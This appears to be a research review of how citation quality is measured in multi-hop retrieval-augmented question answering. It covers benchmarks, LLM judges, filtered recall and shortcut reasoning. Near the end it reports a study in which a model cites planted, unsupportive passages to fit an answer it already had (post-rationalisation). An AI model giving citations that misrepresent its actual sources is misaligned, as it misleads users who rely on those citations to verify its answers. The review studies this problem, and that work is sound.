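| Judge | Single | Union | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.616 | 0.514 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4o | 0.676 | 0.588 | 0.470 | 0.591 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.672 | 0.559 | 0.444 | 0.473 |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 0.593 | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.583 |
| Mistral-v0.3 (7B), trained on CAQA | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.937 | 0.852 |

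GPT-4 was much worse on chains than on single citations, while Qwen-2.5 was about equally mediocre on both. Training on CAQA helped a lot, but chains remained the hardest type. The comparison isn't quite even, because under the construction rules a single triple has nothing to delete. The partially supportive items, which judges found hardest, should therefore come mostly from the other three types.

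Judges not trained on CAQA were poor at recognising partial support and often labelled it as full support. When they judged the whole answer at once, the best F1 was 0.520, from GPT-4 with an example of each label in its prompt. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to shared keywords. If the citation and the answer mention the same names, a judge tends to assume that the citation also states the relation between them. On 200 partially supportive items, human annotators found 58% of the component facts in the citations, while GPT-4 found 84%.

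Judges' weakness with partially supportive citations matters because such citations are common. When Hu and colleagues examined 234 answers from a citing system based on Vicuna-13B, 24.8% had partially supportive citations, more than had contradictory or irrelevant ones.

Breaking the answer into separate facts and judging each one helped some models. Qwen-2.5's score on chains rose from 0.583 to 0.744, while GPT-4o's barely moved, from 0.591 to 0.604. With examples in its prompt, GPT-4o did get better at recognising partial support, where its F1 rose from 0.507 to 0.615, the highest of any judge not trained on CAQA. Splitting the answer plausibly helps judges catch missing links, because a judge that has to look for "Floris's mother was Matilda" as a separate fact is less likely to skip it.

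The high scores after training don't carry over to other data. Vicuna-13B scored 0.933 overall on CAQA, but only 0.38 on 215 ALCE answers that Hu and colleagues labelled by hand. They also ran ALCE's entailment model on those answers and got 0.54 for the simpler choice between supported and unsupported, far below the accuracy Gao and colleagues had found. Input order may explain some of that difference, because the premise-and-hypothesis prompt printed in Hu and colleagues' paper puts the answer before the passages, while ALCE puts the passages first.

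CAQA has limits as a test of multi-hop citations. Its original chains had at most two hops, and most of its citations are only about 25 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a judge doesn't have to find the relevant sentence in a full passage. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones would probably score higher but might still overlook missing links, and CAQA would be a reasonable way to check.

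### What CiteEval changes

An entailment judge reads only the statement and the passages cited for it. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that this is too little to tell a good citation from a bad one. Their judge also reads the question, the rest of the answer and all the retrieved passages, including uncited ones. It rates the citations for each statement from 1 to 5.

The judge first classifies each statement by its source. Statements based on the retrieved passages need citations. CiteEval doesn't score statements that repeat the question, draw on the model's own knowledge or follow from earlier sentences in the answer. "Floris's maternal grandfather was therefore Henry I" would be in the last group if the two preceding sentences had stated the facts, whereas ALCE gives it a 0. In the human annotations, 9.3% of statements depended on earlier sentences.

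For the remaining statements, the judge lists edits that would improve the citations, such as adding missing evidence or deleting a misleading source, and then gives its rating. An answer that cites only the passage on Matilda could now get a low or middling rating instead of a 0, along with an instruction to add the passage on Floris. Xu and colleagues found that human ratings fell more when a citation needed to be added than when one needed to be deleted.

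CiteEval's "cited" mode, meant for products that show users only the cited sources, could hide a missing citation for one hop because its score ignores every statement without a citation. If a model writes "Floris's mother was Matilda of Brabant" with no citation and then cites the passage on Matilda for her father, the missing citation doesn't lower the score. The "full" mode penalises it, so it is the better choice for multi-hop answers.

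On 1,000 answers from four models, CiteEval's ratings of individual statements had a correlation of 0.731 with human ratings, compared with 0.409 for ALCE-style recall. Part of that gain comes from a stronger judge, since an entailment-based recall score that used GPT-4o reached 0.607. The human annotators also followed CiteEval's guidelines, so the test favours a method that shares their definition of a good citation. The questions came from datasets of long answers, with no separate results for multi-hop chains.

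### Retrieved passages counted as citations

A scorer using any method first has to establish what the model cited. Two versions of a study of aircraft software requirements did this differently and reached opposite conclusions.

The study compares five systems for finding evidence to answer questions about 1,132 requirements written in the style of the aviation standard DO-178C. The requirements are linked, for example when one derives from another, and many questions require following several links. GPT-5.4 writes the answers in every system. The simplest system, "vanilla", searches for passages similar to the question and gives the model the top five. GraphRAG starts from eight search results, follows links up to two steps away, and passes on up to 15 requirements. Two "agentic" systems search repeatedly, one of them with access to the links, and an "adaptive" system picks one of the other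 four for each question.

Each system answered 296 questions three times, for a total of 4,440 runs across all systems. All the runs were then repeated with a different embedder, the component that converts text into numbers so that a search can compare texts by meaning. Three of the systems also answered 200 MuSiQue questions.

The first version, *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026), counted the passages that GraphRAG retrieved as citations. On that basis, it reported that GraphRAG cited 11 to 15 sources per answer with a precision of only 0.12 to 0.23. It called this over-citation universal and described the model as one that "dutifully cites every ID it touches". The later version, *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026), extracted the identifiers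 that appear in the answers and scored those separately.

| GraphRAG | Requirements, first embedder | Requirements, second embedder | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages given to the model | 14.9 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| Precision of those passages | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.227 |
| Passages cited in the answer | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Precision of the citations | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.654 |

GPT-5.4 had ignored most of the irrelevant material. Its citations were three to four times as precise as the passages it received.

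Counting retrieved passages penalises systems that retrieve many of them. If a question has two gold passages, precision can't exceed 0.13 for a system that passes 15 passages to the model, but can reach 0.4 for one that passes five, regardless of what the model cites. On two-hop requirements questions with the first embedder, GraphRAG came last of the five systems in the first version, with an F1 of 0.308 against 0.548 for vanilla. In the later version, the two were effectively tied for first, at 0.720 and 0.712. But GraphRAG led on the longer MuSiQue questions in both versions.

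GraphRAG had an unfair advantage on MuSiQue because the links connected only gold passages. Akarsu and colleagues added links between distractors and reran the test. GraphRAG's F1 fell by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the number of hops, but it still beat vanilla RAG.

The later version calls its scores "ALCE-style", but they are ordinary citation precision, recall and F1, computed by comparing citations with gold identifiers, without an entailment judge. The first version describes the requirements as anonymised proprietary documents, while the later one says that GPT-5.4 generated them from a hand-written outline. If the later description is right, the same model wrote the sources and the answers, and the absolute scores may not hold for real requirements.

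### Does a judge agree with itself?

Akarsu and colleagues did use model judges for a different measure. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer was faithful to the retrieved passages as a whole. This measure doesn't show which passages the answering model relied on. The researchers then tested whether the judges would repeat their verdicts on the same 300 items.

| Judge and test | Raw agreement | Kappa |
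|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, same inputs, same day | 0.88 | 0.764 |
| GPT-5.4, same inputs, eleven weeks apart | 0.56 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4.1, same inputs, eleven weeks apart | 0.48 and 0.51 | −0.05 and 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 has two results because it was tested on the outputs from both embedders. Kappa measures how much of the distance from chance agreement to perfect agreement the observed agreement covers, and by this measure the later figures are bad. Both GPT-5.4 results imply a chance agreement of about 0.49, as one would expect when yes and no are roughly equally common. An agreement of 0.88 covers most of the distance from 0.49 to 1, while an agreement of 0.56 covers about a seventh of it.

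Both judges had become more lenient, with GPT-5.4's share of "faithful" verdicts rising by 15 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 41. The same-day test had already measured random noise, which didn't explain the change. The paper gives dated version names for both models, so specifying a version doesn't seem to guarantee consistent verdicts.

Another test kept the same questions but changed the embedder. GPT-5.4's verdict changed on 41% of items, and GPT-4.1's on 26%. Some of those changes may be legitimate, because the retrieved passages and answers differed in 94% of cases. The eleven-week comparison is more worrying because the input had not changed.

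Kappa can also exaggerate disagreement. If two judges each say "faithful" 95% of the time, they will agree on 90.5% of items by chance, and an actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only about 0.05. Akarsu and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts. On MuSiQue, GPT-4.1 called 88% of the answers faithful and GPT-5.4 called 47% faithful, and agreement was low on both statistics, with a kappa of 0.02 and an AC1 of 0.08.

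These results come from two judges made by one company, each reading up to 15 passages at a time. A judge that reads only two cited passages has an easier task and may well be more consistent, but an evaluator would have to test that before comparing scores from different months.

### Gold labels or a judge

On HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, an evaluator can use either gold labels or a judge. Gold labels give the same score every time and are very good at detecting a missing upstream passage, because the scorer only has to check whether each gold passage was cited. Judges are weakest at detecting this error, because they treat the right names in the answer-bearing passage as evidence for the missing step.

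Gold labels miss valid citations that nobody marked, and a judge can help with those. It would be sensible to count the cited gold passages first and use a judge only for cited passages without a gold label.

Without gold labels, an evaluator has to use a judge, and should first measure how often the judge accepts an answer when the cited passages lack a fact it depends on. The multi-hop datasets make this easy to test. The evaluator can give the judge a correct answer with all its gold passages, then remove one passage and ask again. The verdict should change from supported to unsupported, unless the remaining passages contain the missing fact. Any comparison between systems should also use verdicts from the same judge, collected at the same time.

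## Which passages go uncited when the answer is right

With gold labels, a researcher can see which passage is missing when a right answer has incomplete citations. Buchmann and Gurevych built a benchmark, CiteControl, to test how these omissions depend on the relation between the answer and its evidence. Their study first appeared in 2025. The 2026 version replaces two of the datasets and covers 18 models from five families. Sixteen are open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2.

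### The datasets and the prompt

Each model receives a question and about 20 passages, and must give a short answer followed by the numbers of the passages a reader would need to verify it. The example in the MuSiQue prompt is a question about when the institute that owned *The Collegian* was founded, with the answer "1960" and citations to two passages.

The questions come from four datasets, which differ in how many passages the answer depends on and whether those passages contain the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych call evidence explicit if it contains the answer word for word, and implicit if it is relevant but does not.

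| Dataset | Questions tested | Evidence for each question | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 2,087 | 1 passage | Explicit |
| BoolQ-M | 2,173 | 1 passage | Implicit |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 2 to 4 passages in a chain | Explicit for the last passage, implicit for the others |
| NeoQA | 1,157 | 2 articles, in a chain or combined | Explicit for the last article in a chain, otherwise implicit |

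RepliQA answers are phrases taken from the passage, while BoolQ-M answers are yes or no, so the passage settles the question without containing the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych made BoolQ-M by having a language model replace the real entities in an older dataset, BoolQ, with fictional ones, which stops models from answering from what they learned in training.

In NeoQA, the model answers questions about invented news articles by choosing from six possible answers. Some questions are two-hop chains. Others ask how much time passed between two events, such as one company sharing the findings of a review and another discovering a fault in its surveillance cameras. Neither article states the answer, "28 days", so the model has to calculate it from two dates.

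The distractors also differ. BoolQ-M uses 19 paragraphs picked at random from other questions, and NeoQA uses articles from the same fictional timeline. MuSiQue's distractors are the hardest to rule out, because Trivedi and colleagues chose them to look like real evidence.

### Filtered recall

CiteControl's main measure is citation recall with a cap on the number of citations that count. Let G be the set of gold passages for a question, and C(k) the first k passages that the model cites. Then

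recall at k = |C(k) ∩ G| / |G|, with k = |G| + 1.

The Floris question has two gold passages, so k is 3. An answer that cites only the passage on Matilda scores 0.5. One that cites both gold passages and a distractor scores 1, because the measure allows one extra citation. Citations after the third don't count, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything.

Buchmann and Gurevych separate citation failure from response failure by averaging this recall only over the questions that the model answered correctly, which they call filtered recall. An answer counts as correct if it scores above 0.7, using answer F1 on RepliQA and MuSiQue and exact match on the other two datasets. Any shortfall in filtered recall is therefore a failure to cite the evidence for an acceptable answer.

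The filter makes a considerable difference on MuSiQue. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, cited 62.5% of the gold passages over all questions, but 76.1% on the 54.4% of questions it answered correctly. These figures imply a recall of about 46% on the questions it got wrong. The unfiltered score understates how well the model cites, because the model had probably not found the right evidence for many of those questions.

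### Near-perfect citation of one passage, omissions from chains

The table gives filtered recall for eight of the models, as percentages. The last column shows how many MuSiQue questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA | MuSiQue questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 | 36.4 |
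| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 75.4 | 72.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 | 68.6 |

Every open model with at least three billion parameters scored above 95 on RepliQA and BoolQ-M, which test whether a model can cite a single passage. On MuSiQue, none of the 18 models scored above 87. A model that always cited only the answer-bearing passage would score 50 on two-hop questions, 33 on three-hop questions and 25 on four-hop questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.3, only a little better than that.

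Larger models usually did better, but not always. Llama-3.3-70B had lower filtered recall on MuSiQue than Llama-3.1-8B, and also answered fewer questions correctly.

Average recall makes incomplete citations look rarer than they are, because an answer that cites only one of two gold passages still gets half credit. GPT-5.2 had a filtered recall of 87.0 on MuSiQue, but 504 of its about 1,660 correct answers (about 30%) left at least one gold passage uncited. On NeoQA, about 12% of its correct answers did.

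Most of the MuSiQue failures were omissions. In the 504 incomplete cases, GPT-5.2 gave on average one citation fewer than the question required, and 88.8% of the passages it cited were gold. On NeoQA it fell short by 0.6 citations on average, but its precision was lower, at 82.5%, which suggests that it more often cited a wrong article in place of the missing one.

### Why upstream passages go missing

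Recall also depends on a passage's position in the chain. Buchmann and Gurevych found that it was highest for the passage containing the answer and lower for passages earlier in the chain.

This is probably because a short answer contains very little that relates to the earlier steps. In the example about *The Collegian*, "1960" should appear in the passage on the institute's founding, but nothing in that answer connects it with the newspaper's owner. The model has to return to the question or retrace its reasoning to determine that the other passage is also needed.

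Buchmann and Gurevych measured what share of the answer's words, and of the question's words, appears in each passage. The table shows the average for each kind of passage.

| Passage | Share of answer's words | Share of question's words |
|---|---|---|
| RepliQA, evidence | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RepliQA, distractors | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| BoolQ-M, evidence | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| BoolQ-M, distractors | 0.02 | 0.27 |
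| MuSiQue, last passage in the chain | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| MuSiQue, one step earlier | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| MuSiQue, two steps earlier | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| MuSiQue, three steps earlier | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| MuSiQue, distractors | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| NeoQA chain, last article | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| NeoQA chain, earlier article | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| NeoQA chain, distractors | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| NeoQA time span, evidence | 0.17 | 0.67 |
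| NeoQA time span, distractors | 0.14 | 0.54 |

In MuSiQue, the last passage contains nearly all of the answer's words, while upstream passages contain about as few as the distractors do. The question's words don't set the upstream passages apart either, because the distractors share just as many of them. A model can therefore recognise an upstream passage only by working out its place in the chain. (The NeoQA chains are weaker evidence here. Buchmann and Gurevych decided which article came last by checking which shared more words with the answer, so the difference in the answer column partly reflects their method.)

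A search that starts from the question is more likely to miss the end of a chain than the beginning, the opposite of what happens when a model chooses citations to match its answer. *Verification Without Sufficiency* measured how well an embedding comparison, which matches texts by meaning, separates gold paragraphs from distractors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 543 chained HotpotQA questions, upstream paragraphs scored 0.927 and answer-bearing ones 0.796. The difference was larger on chained questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, at 0.979 against 0.708. In one HotpotQA example, the answer-bearing paragraph is about Shirley Temple, whom the question never names.

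In the same paper, Buchmann and Gurevych propose Citention, a method for repairing citations, and its results fit this explanation. The components that work from the answer's words helped most with the passage containing the answer, while a retriever that also uses the question did best on upstream passages.

Another result in *Verification Without Sufficiency* is only weak evidence against the shared-words explanation. The paper tested how well an entailment model could pick out gold paragraphs in HotpotQA when given a statement containing the correct answer. The model scored 0.681 on paragraphs that contain the answer and 0.652 on those that don't, so having the answer in both texts barely helped. But an entailment model has to decide whether one paragraph proves the whole statement, which neither paragraph in a chain does, while a model choosing citations only has to notice that a paragraph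 is relevant.

### Testing the explanation on BoolQ-M

On BoolQ-M, all but the smallest models cited the right passage almost every time, even though an answer like "yes" doesn't help locate a passage. These models therefore don't cite only passages that contain their answers, and implicit evidence is not enough to cause an omission.

The question probably makes up for the uninformative answer. On average, the BoolQ-M evidence contains 72% of the question's words, compared with 27% for the distractors. Buchmann and Gurevych also ran two retrievers on the same passages, using the question and the correct answer as the query. Dragon, which compares texts by meaning, found the right BoolQ-M passage every time, the same score as GPT-5.2. BM25, which matches words, scored 68.3.

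That makes BoolQ-M an easy test. A model only has to find the one paragraph on the right subject among 19 chosen at random, and give one citation. The result shows that models can cite a passage that doesn't contain the answer when the question clearly identifies that passage, but not that they could do so among MuSiQue's distractors or that they would add a second citation.

On MuSiQue, the retriever Dragon scored 70.4, higher than 13 of the 18 language models, but the comparison favours Dragon. It is given the correct answer and always returns one passage more than the question needs, while a language model has to determine how many to cite. The scores also cover different questions, since each language model is scored only on those it answered correctly and Dragon is scored on all of them.

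### Chained and time-span questions in NeoQA

NeoQA tests the explanation on questions that need two citations. A complete set of citations always includes at least one article that doesn't state the answer, and in time-span questions neither article states it. GPT-5.2 still gave complete citations with about 88% of its right answers, so it was able to cite implicit evidence alongside other sources.

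In NeoQA, too, the question's wording helps identify the articles needed to answer it. A time-span question describes both events, and the two gold articles contain 67% of its words, compared with 54% for the distractors. In NeoQA's chains, the earlier article contains 71% of the question's words, compared with 50% for the distractors. MuSiQue's upstream passages have no such advantage, which may be why 15 of the 18 models had higher filtered recall on NeoQA. Other differences, such as NeoQA's answer options and its limit of two required articles per question, could also contribute.

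The same problem affects comparisons between the two types of NeoQA question. They differ in the reasoning they require and in how directly the question identifies the evidence. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (2026), a study of search for two-hop questions, describes the second difference. A question about which of two people was born earlier names both of them. "What nationality is the director of Film X?" refers to the director only through the film, so a search needs the passage on the film to identify the director. Time-span questions are like the question about birth dates. If a model cites their evidence more completely than the evidence for chains, the wording of the questions could be the reason, so the difference alone doesn't show that chained reasoning causes omissions.

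NeoQA helps rule out another explanation for missing citations, that models answer from memory. MuSiQue draws on Wikipedia, so a model may sometimes remember the answer and cite only the passage that confirms it. NeoQA's events are invented, so no model could remember them from training, yet citations were still often incomplete. Filtered recall was 61.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 81.4 for Qwen3-32B.

### Does it help to reason first?

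All the models were instructed to keep the answer short and "not provide any explanation". This seriously limits how far the results apply to ordinary use, where a model often writes a paragraph. A fuller answer might say that Floris's mother was Matilda and that Matilda's father was Henry I. The first statement contains the names in the upstream passage, so if the explanation based on wording is right, models should omit that passage's citation less often in such answers.

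Reasoning models provide a partial test because they write out their working before the final answer, and that working may include every link in the chain even if the answer is one word. Buchmann and Gurevych switched this working off for the Qwen3 models in the 2025 version of the study but left it on in the 2026 version.

| Model | Dataset | Filtered recall, working off (2025) | Filtered recall, working on (2026) |
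|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MuSiQue | 45.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NeoQA | 38.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 68.8 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | NeoQA | 72.0 | 80.8 |

Both models improved on NeoQA, but neither improved on MuSiQue, where the gain should be larger if the wording explanation is right. This may be because a model with reasoning switched on can answer harder questions, some with longer chains, which then enter the filtered average and may pull it down. A fair test would compare the two settings on questions the model answers correctly in both. Without that test, the wording explanation is plausible but unproven.

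### Which answers pass the filter

The 0.7 threshold has the weaknesses of answer F1. If the reference answer were "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", it would accept the wrong answer "Henry II, Duke of Brabant" and reject the right answer "Henry I". MuSiQue's reference answers average only 2.3 words, which limits such partial matches, but some of the supposed citation failures may still be response failures.

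Filtering for correct answers also keeps lucky guesses. Llama-3.2-1B chose the right option on 19.1% of NeoQA questions, while guessing at random among six options would give 16.7%. Many of its right answers were probably luck, and a model that guesses has no particular evidence to cite. Its filtered recall of 8.6 is therefore weak evidence of how it cites answers it has worked out from the articles.

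Filtered scores cover only the questions a model answered correctly, so no two models are scored on quite the same questions. A stronger model answers more of the hard questions correctly and must cite evidence for those too, so differences in filtered recall may understate its advantage. Qwen3-0.6B answered only 1.1% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so its filtered recall of 50.0 is based on about 27 answers.

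Most of the models tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones have overtaken GPT-5.2. Filtered recall on MuSiQue was 54.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 87.0 for GPT-5.2, so current models may well omit fewer passages. CiteControl does not show whether the remaining omissions would disappear.

### Uncited passages that the model used

A missing citation does not prove that the model ignored the passage. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examined two-hop questions whose two documents can be in different languages, erasing parts of the input to measure how much each document contributed to the right answer. The first document contributed even when the model answered the whole question correctly but failed to identify the bridge entity from that document.

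The same could be true of a model that answers "Henry I, Duke of Brabant" and cites only the passage on Matilda. One way to investigate is to remove the passage on Floris and see whether the answer changes.

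## Right answers reached without the full chain of evidence

If a researcher removes the passage on Floris and the model still answers "Henry I, Duke of Brabant", the model evidently didn't need that passage to get the answer right. It may have used a shortcut in the question, memorized the answer during training, or guessed.

### Shortcuts, memory and luck

One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. One gold paragraph says the reserve protects bonobos, and the other gives the bonobo's former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But Min, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) that only one of the ten supplied paragraphs is about an animal. A model can copy the former name from that paragraph without learning which animal the reserve protects. If it cites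 only that paragraph, the citation is faithful because the model used nothing else, but the paragraph doesn't support the whole answer.

A model can also answer correctly from memory. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, give the example of a model that, with no passages to read, correctly named Mike Medavoy as the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. A model may do this without first recalling the distributor. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes "shortcut neurons", units inside a model that link the first entity in a chain directly to the last. It also reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three in tests that removed such direct links.

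A model is more likely to guess correctly when there are few possible answers. "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" has two, so a model that knows neither date will be right half the time by guessing. Guessing can also work on questions that require a chain of facts. Another HotpotQA question asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and the supplied paragraphs mention several universities. A model that picked one of three at random would be right a third of the time. A model can also make a mistake partway through and still reach the right answer, which is why *Beyond the Answer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning steps as well as the result.

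### Single-paragraph models on HotpotQA

In 2019, Min and colleagues tested how well a model could do on HotpotQA without combining paragraphs. They adapted BERT, an early language model from Google, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and estimated how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The system output the answer from the paragraph where that estimate was lowest. It reached an answer F1 of 67.08, compared with 69.76 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

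People could also answer without one of the hops. On 200 chained questions, people who saw all ten paragraphs scored an F1 of 87.37, and another group who did not see the upstream paragraph scored 82.06.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 chained questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, usually because only one paragraph mentioned an entity of the right type. Another 26 contained redundant clues. One of these describes a man as the founder of Kaiser Ventures, as an American industrialist and as the father of modern American shipbuilding, though the first clue alone identifies him. Eight needed only one fact to begin with, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

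Stronger distractors were of limited help. When the researchers chose distractors that their model mistook for evidence, its F1 fell to 46.84, but F1 recovered to 60.10 after they retrained the model on questions with similar distractors.

### The test for disconnected reasoning

These results showed that a model could score well without combining paragraphs, but they did not show whether models that read all ten paragraphs combined them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test for this. They call it disconnected reasoning when a model finds each piece of evidence without using one to find the other. Their example is a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. A model could look for any paragraph about a country's independence and any paragraph about the start of the Cold War, without checking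 that the years match.

For a question with gold passages f₁ and f₂ among the supplied passages C, the test has three steps:

1. Run the model on C without f₁, and again on C without f₂.
2. Keep whichever of the two answers the model gave with more confidence, and pool the supporting passages it chose in the two runs.
3. Score the result as usual, but give each question no more credit than the model earned on it with all the passages present.

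The model never sees both gold passages together, so any score it gets must come from disconnected reasoning or from memory. XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by this estimate only 17.5 points of that came from connecting the two passages. A much simpler model gained about as many points that way, so most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA had come from better shortcuts.

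When Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet on these incomplete inputs and pooled the passages it chose in the two runs, the F1 was 91.2. A model can therefore cite both gold passages without having connected them, so a high citation F1 is weak evidence that it followed the chain.

Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test counts reasoning as disconnected even when a model remembers the missing fact and connects it properly to the remaining passage. The test also measures what a model can do without a passage, which may differ from what it does when the passage is there.

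BERT and XLNet are outdated, and we can infer little about current models from their scores. But HotpotQA's questions haven't changed, so they still contain shortcuts that let a model answer without the full chain of evidence.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The same four researchers then built MuSiQue. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes a k-hop chain with probability pᵏ. As the chain grows, pᵏ shrinks, but the model's chance r of answering the last step without the earlier ones does not. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, following the chain succeeds 81% of the time on two-hop questions but only 66% of the time on four-hop questions, where the 70% shortcut works more often. Trivedi and colleagues therefore wanted questions for which r is lower than pᵏ.

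The researchers filtered the single-hop questions before joining them. When a question depended on an earlier answer, they hid that answer and tested whether trained models could still answer the question. For the Floris question, "Who was Matilda of Brabant's father?" would become "Who was ___'s father?" If the models could still pick out Henry I from ten paragraphs, the question would be rejected. Only 26.5% of the dependent questions passed. The researchers also discarded opening questions that the models could answer without any passage, and prevented single-hop questions, answers and gold paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test data.

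The table compares MuSiQue with the two older datasets. All scores are F1.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Answers by disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Gold passages found by disconnected reasoning | 93.0 | 98.5 | 63.4 |
| Gold passages found without seeing the question | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |

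The bottom row matters most for scoring citations because it shows that a model could find nearly all the gold passages in 2WikiMultiHopQA without seeing the question. Trivedi and colleagues avoided this in MuSiQue mainly by drawing distractors from the gold paragraphs of other questions. When they drew distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that never saw the question found gold passages with an F1 of 66.4.

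Removing the filter raised the single-paragraph model's answer F1 from 32.0 to 59.2. Replacing the careful split between training and test data with an ordinary random split raised it to 85.1.

MuSiQue offers less protection against models answering from memory. Its check for questions that models could answer without passages covered only the first question in each chain and used small models from 2020. A current model has probably memorized far more of Wikipedia.

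### What newer tests find

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the disconnected-reasoning test to newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also had a language model write new questions, called CRUMQs, that draw on several chunks of text. At least one chunk comes from a recent article outside the document collection, so a system limited to that collection can't fully answer them. For the disconnected-reasoning test, however, the researchers supplied all the evidence.

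The CRUMQs paper defines cheatability as a model's F1 on the disconnected-reasoning test divided by its F1 with all the evidence. For answers, cheatability reached 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an earlier benchmark of questions about news articles, and at most 23.6% on CRUMQs. The paper's headline figure, an 81.0% reduction in cheatability, is the largest it reports, and it compares CRUMQs only with MultiHop-RAG, not with HotpotQA or MuSiQue.

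MuSiQue looks less impressive by the same ratio. The model that scored 37.8 with disconnected reasoning had an answer F1 of 47.3 with all the passages, which gives a cheatability of 80%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the figures are 63.4 and 79.5, which also give 80%. Both scores are therefore lower on MuSiQue, in about the same proportion. This comparison is rough because the researchers trained the model separately for each condition.

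To prevent models from answering from memory, Yun and colleagues rewrote MuSiQue's gold passages around fictional entities but kept the questions. For the Floris question, this would mean giving Floris an invented mother and maternal grandfather. Without passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro got no exact matches on the fictional version, so memory didn't help. With passages, its exact-match score was 59.08 on the original facts and 50.86 on the fictional ones. The score fell further, to 47.74, when the researchers added distractor chains that branch off at different hops.

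The drop of about eight points is an imprecise measure of how often the model had relied on memory, because some of it may come from the model tending to reject passages that contradict its memorized facts. Yun and colleagues also warn that the rewriting may have left stylistic traces.

A simpler check is to ask about each hop separately. Yun and colleagues describe a model that correctly placed racing driver Mark Dismore's birthplace in Hancock County after reading a paragraph about Greenfield, Indiana, but replied that the question was unanswerable when asked where Dismore was born. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) had earlier found the same pattern on HotpotQA, where several leading models failed many of the sub-questions of questions they had answered correctly. *Omanic* (2026) provides 967 four-hop questions with an answer for every step, so evaluators can run this check on longer chains.

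### Citations added to fit the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call it post-rationalisation when a model cites a passage to fit an answer it already has (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*). They tested for it in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources.

The model first answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited some of them. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, usually about four tokens long, to the end of a passage that didn't support the claim, and ran the model again. In one case they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage for the claim that Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.

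The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from an unrelated question, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% (273 of 476) when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it. These figures exclude runs in which the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

Wallat and colleagues' 57% figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in one model, under the condition where that happened most. They summarise it as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the figure as a fact about current RAG systems in general. The experiment did not measure what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful.

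A citation to the planted phrase also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. In the Carl Weathers case, the model kept its two original citations and added the altered passage. It could have read the answer in one of the original passages and then cited every passage that contained the name. The result does show that matching words can be enough to produce a citation.

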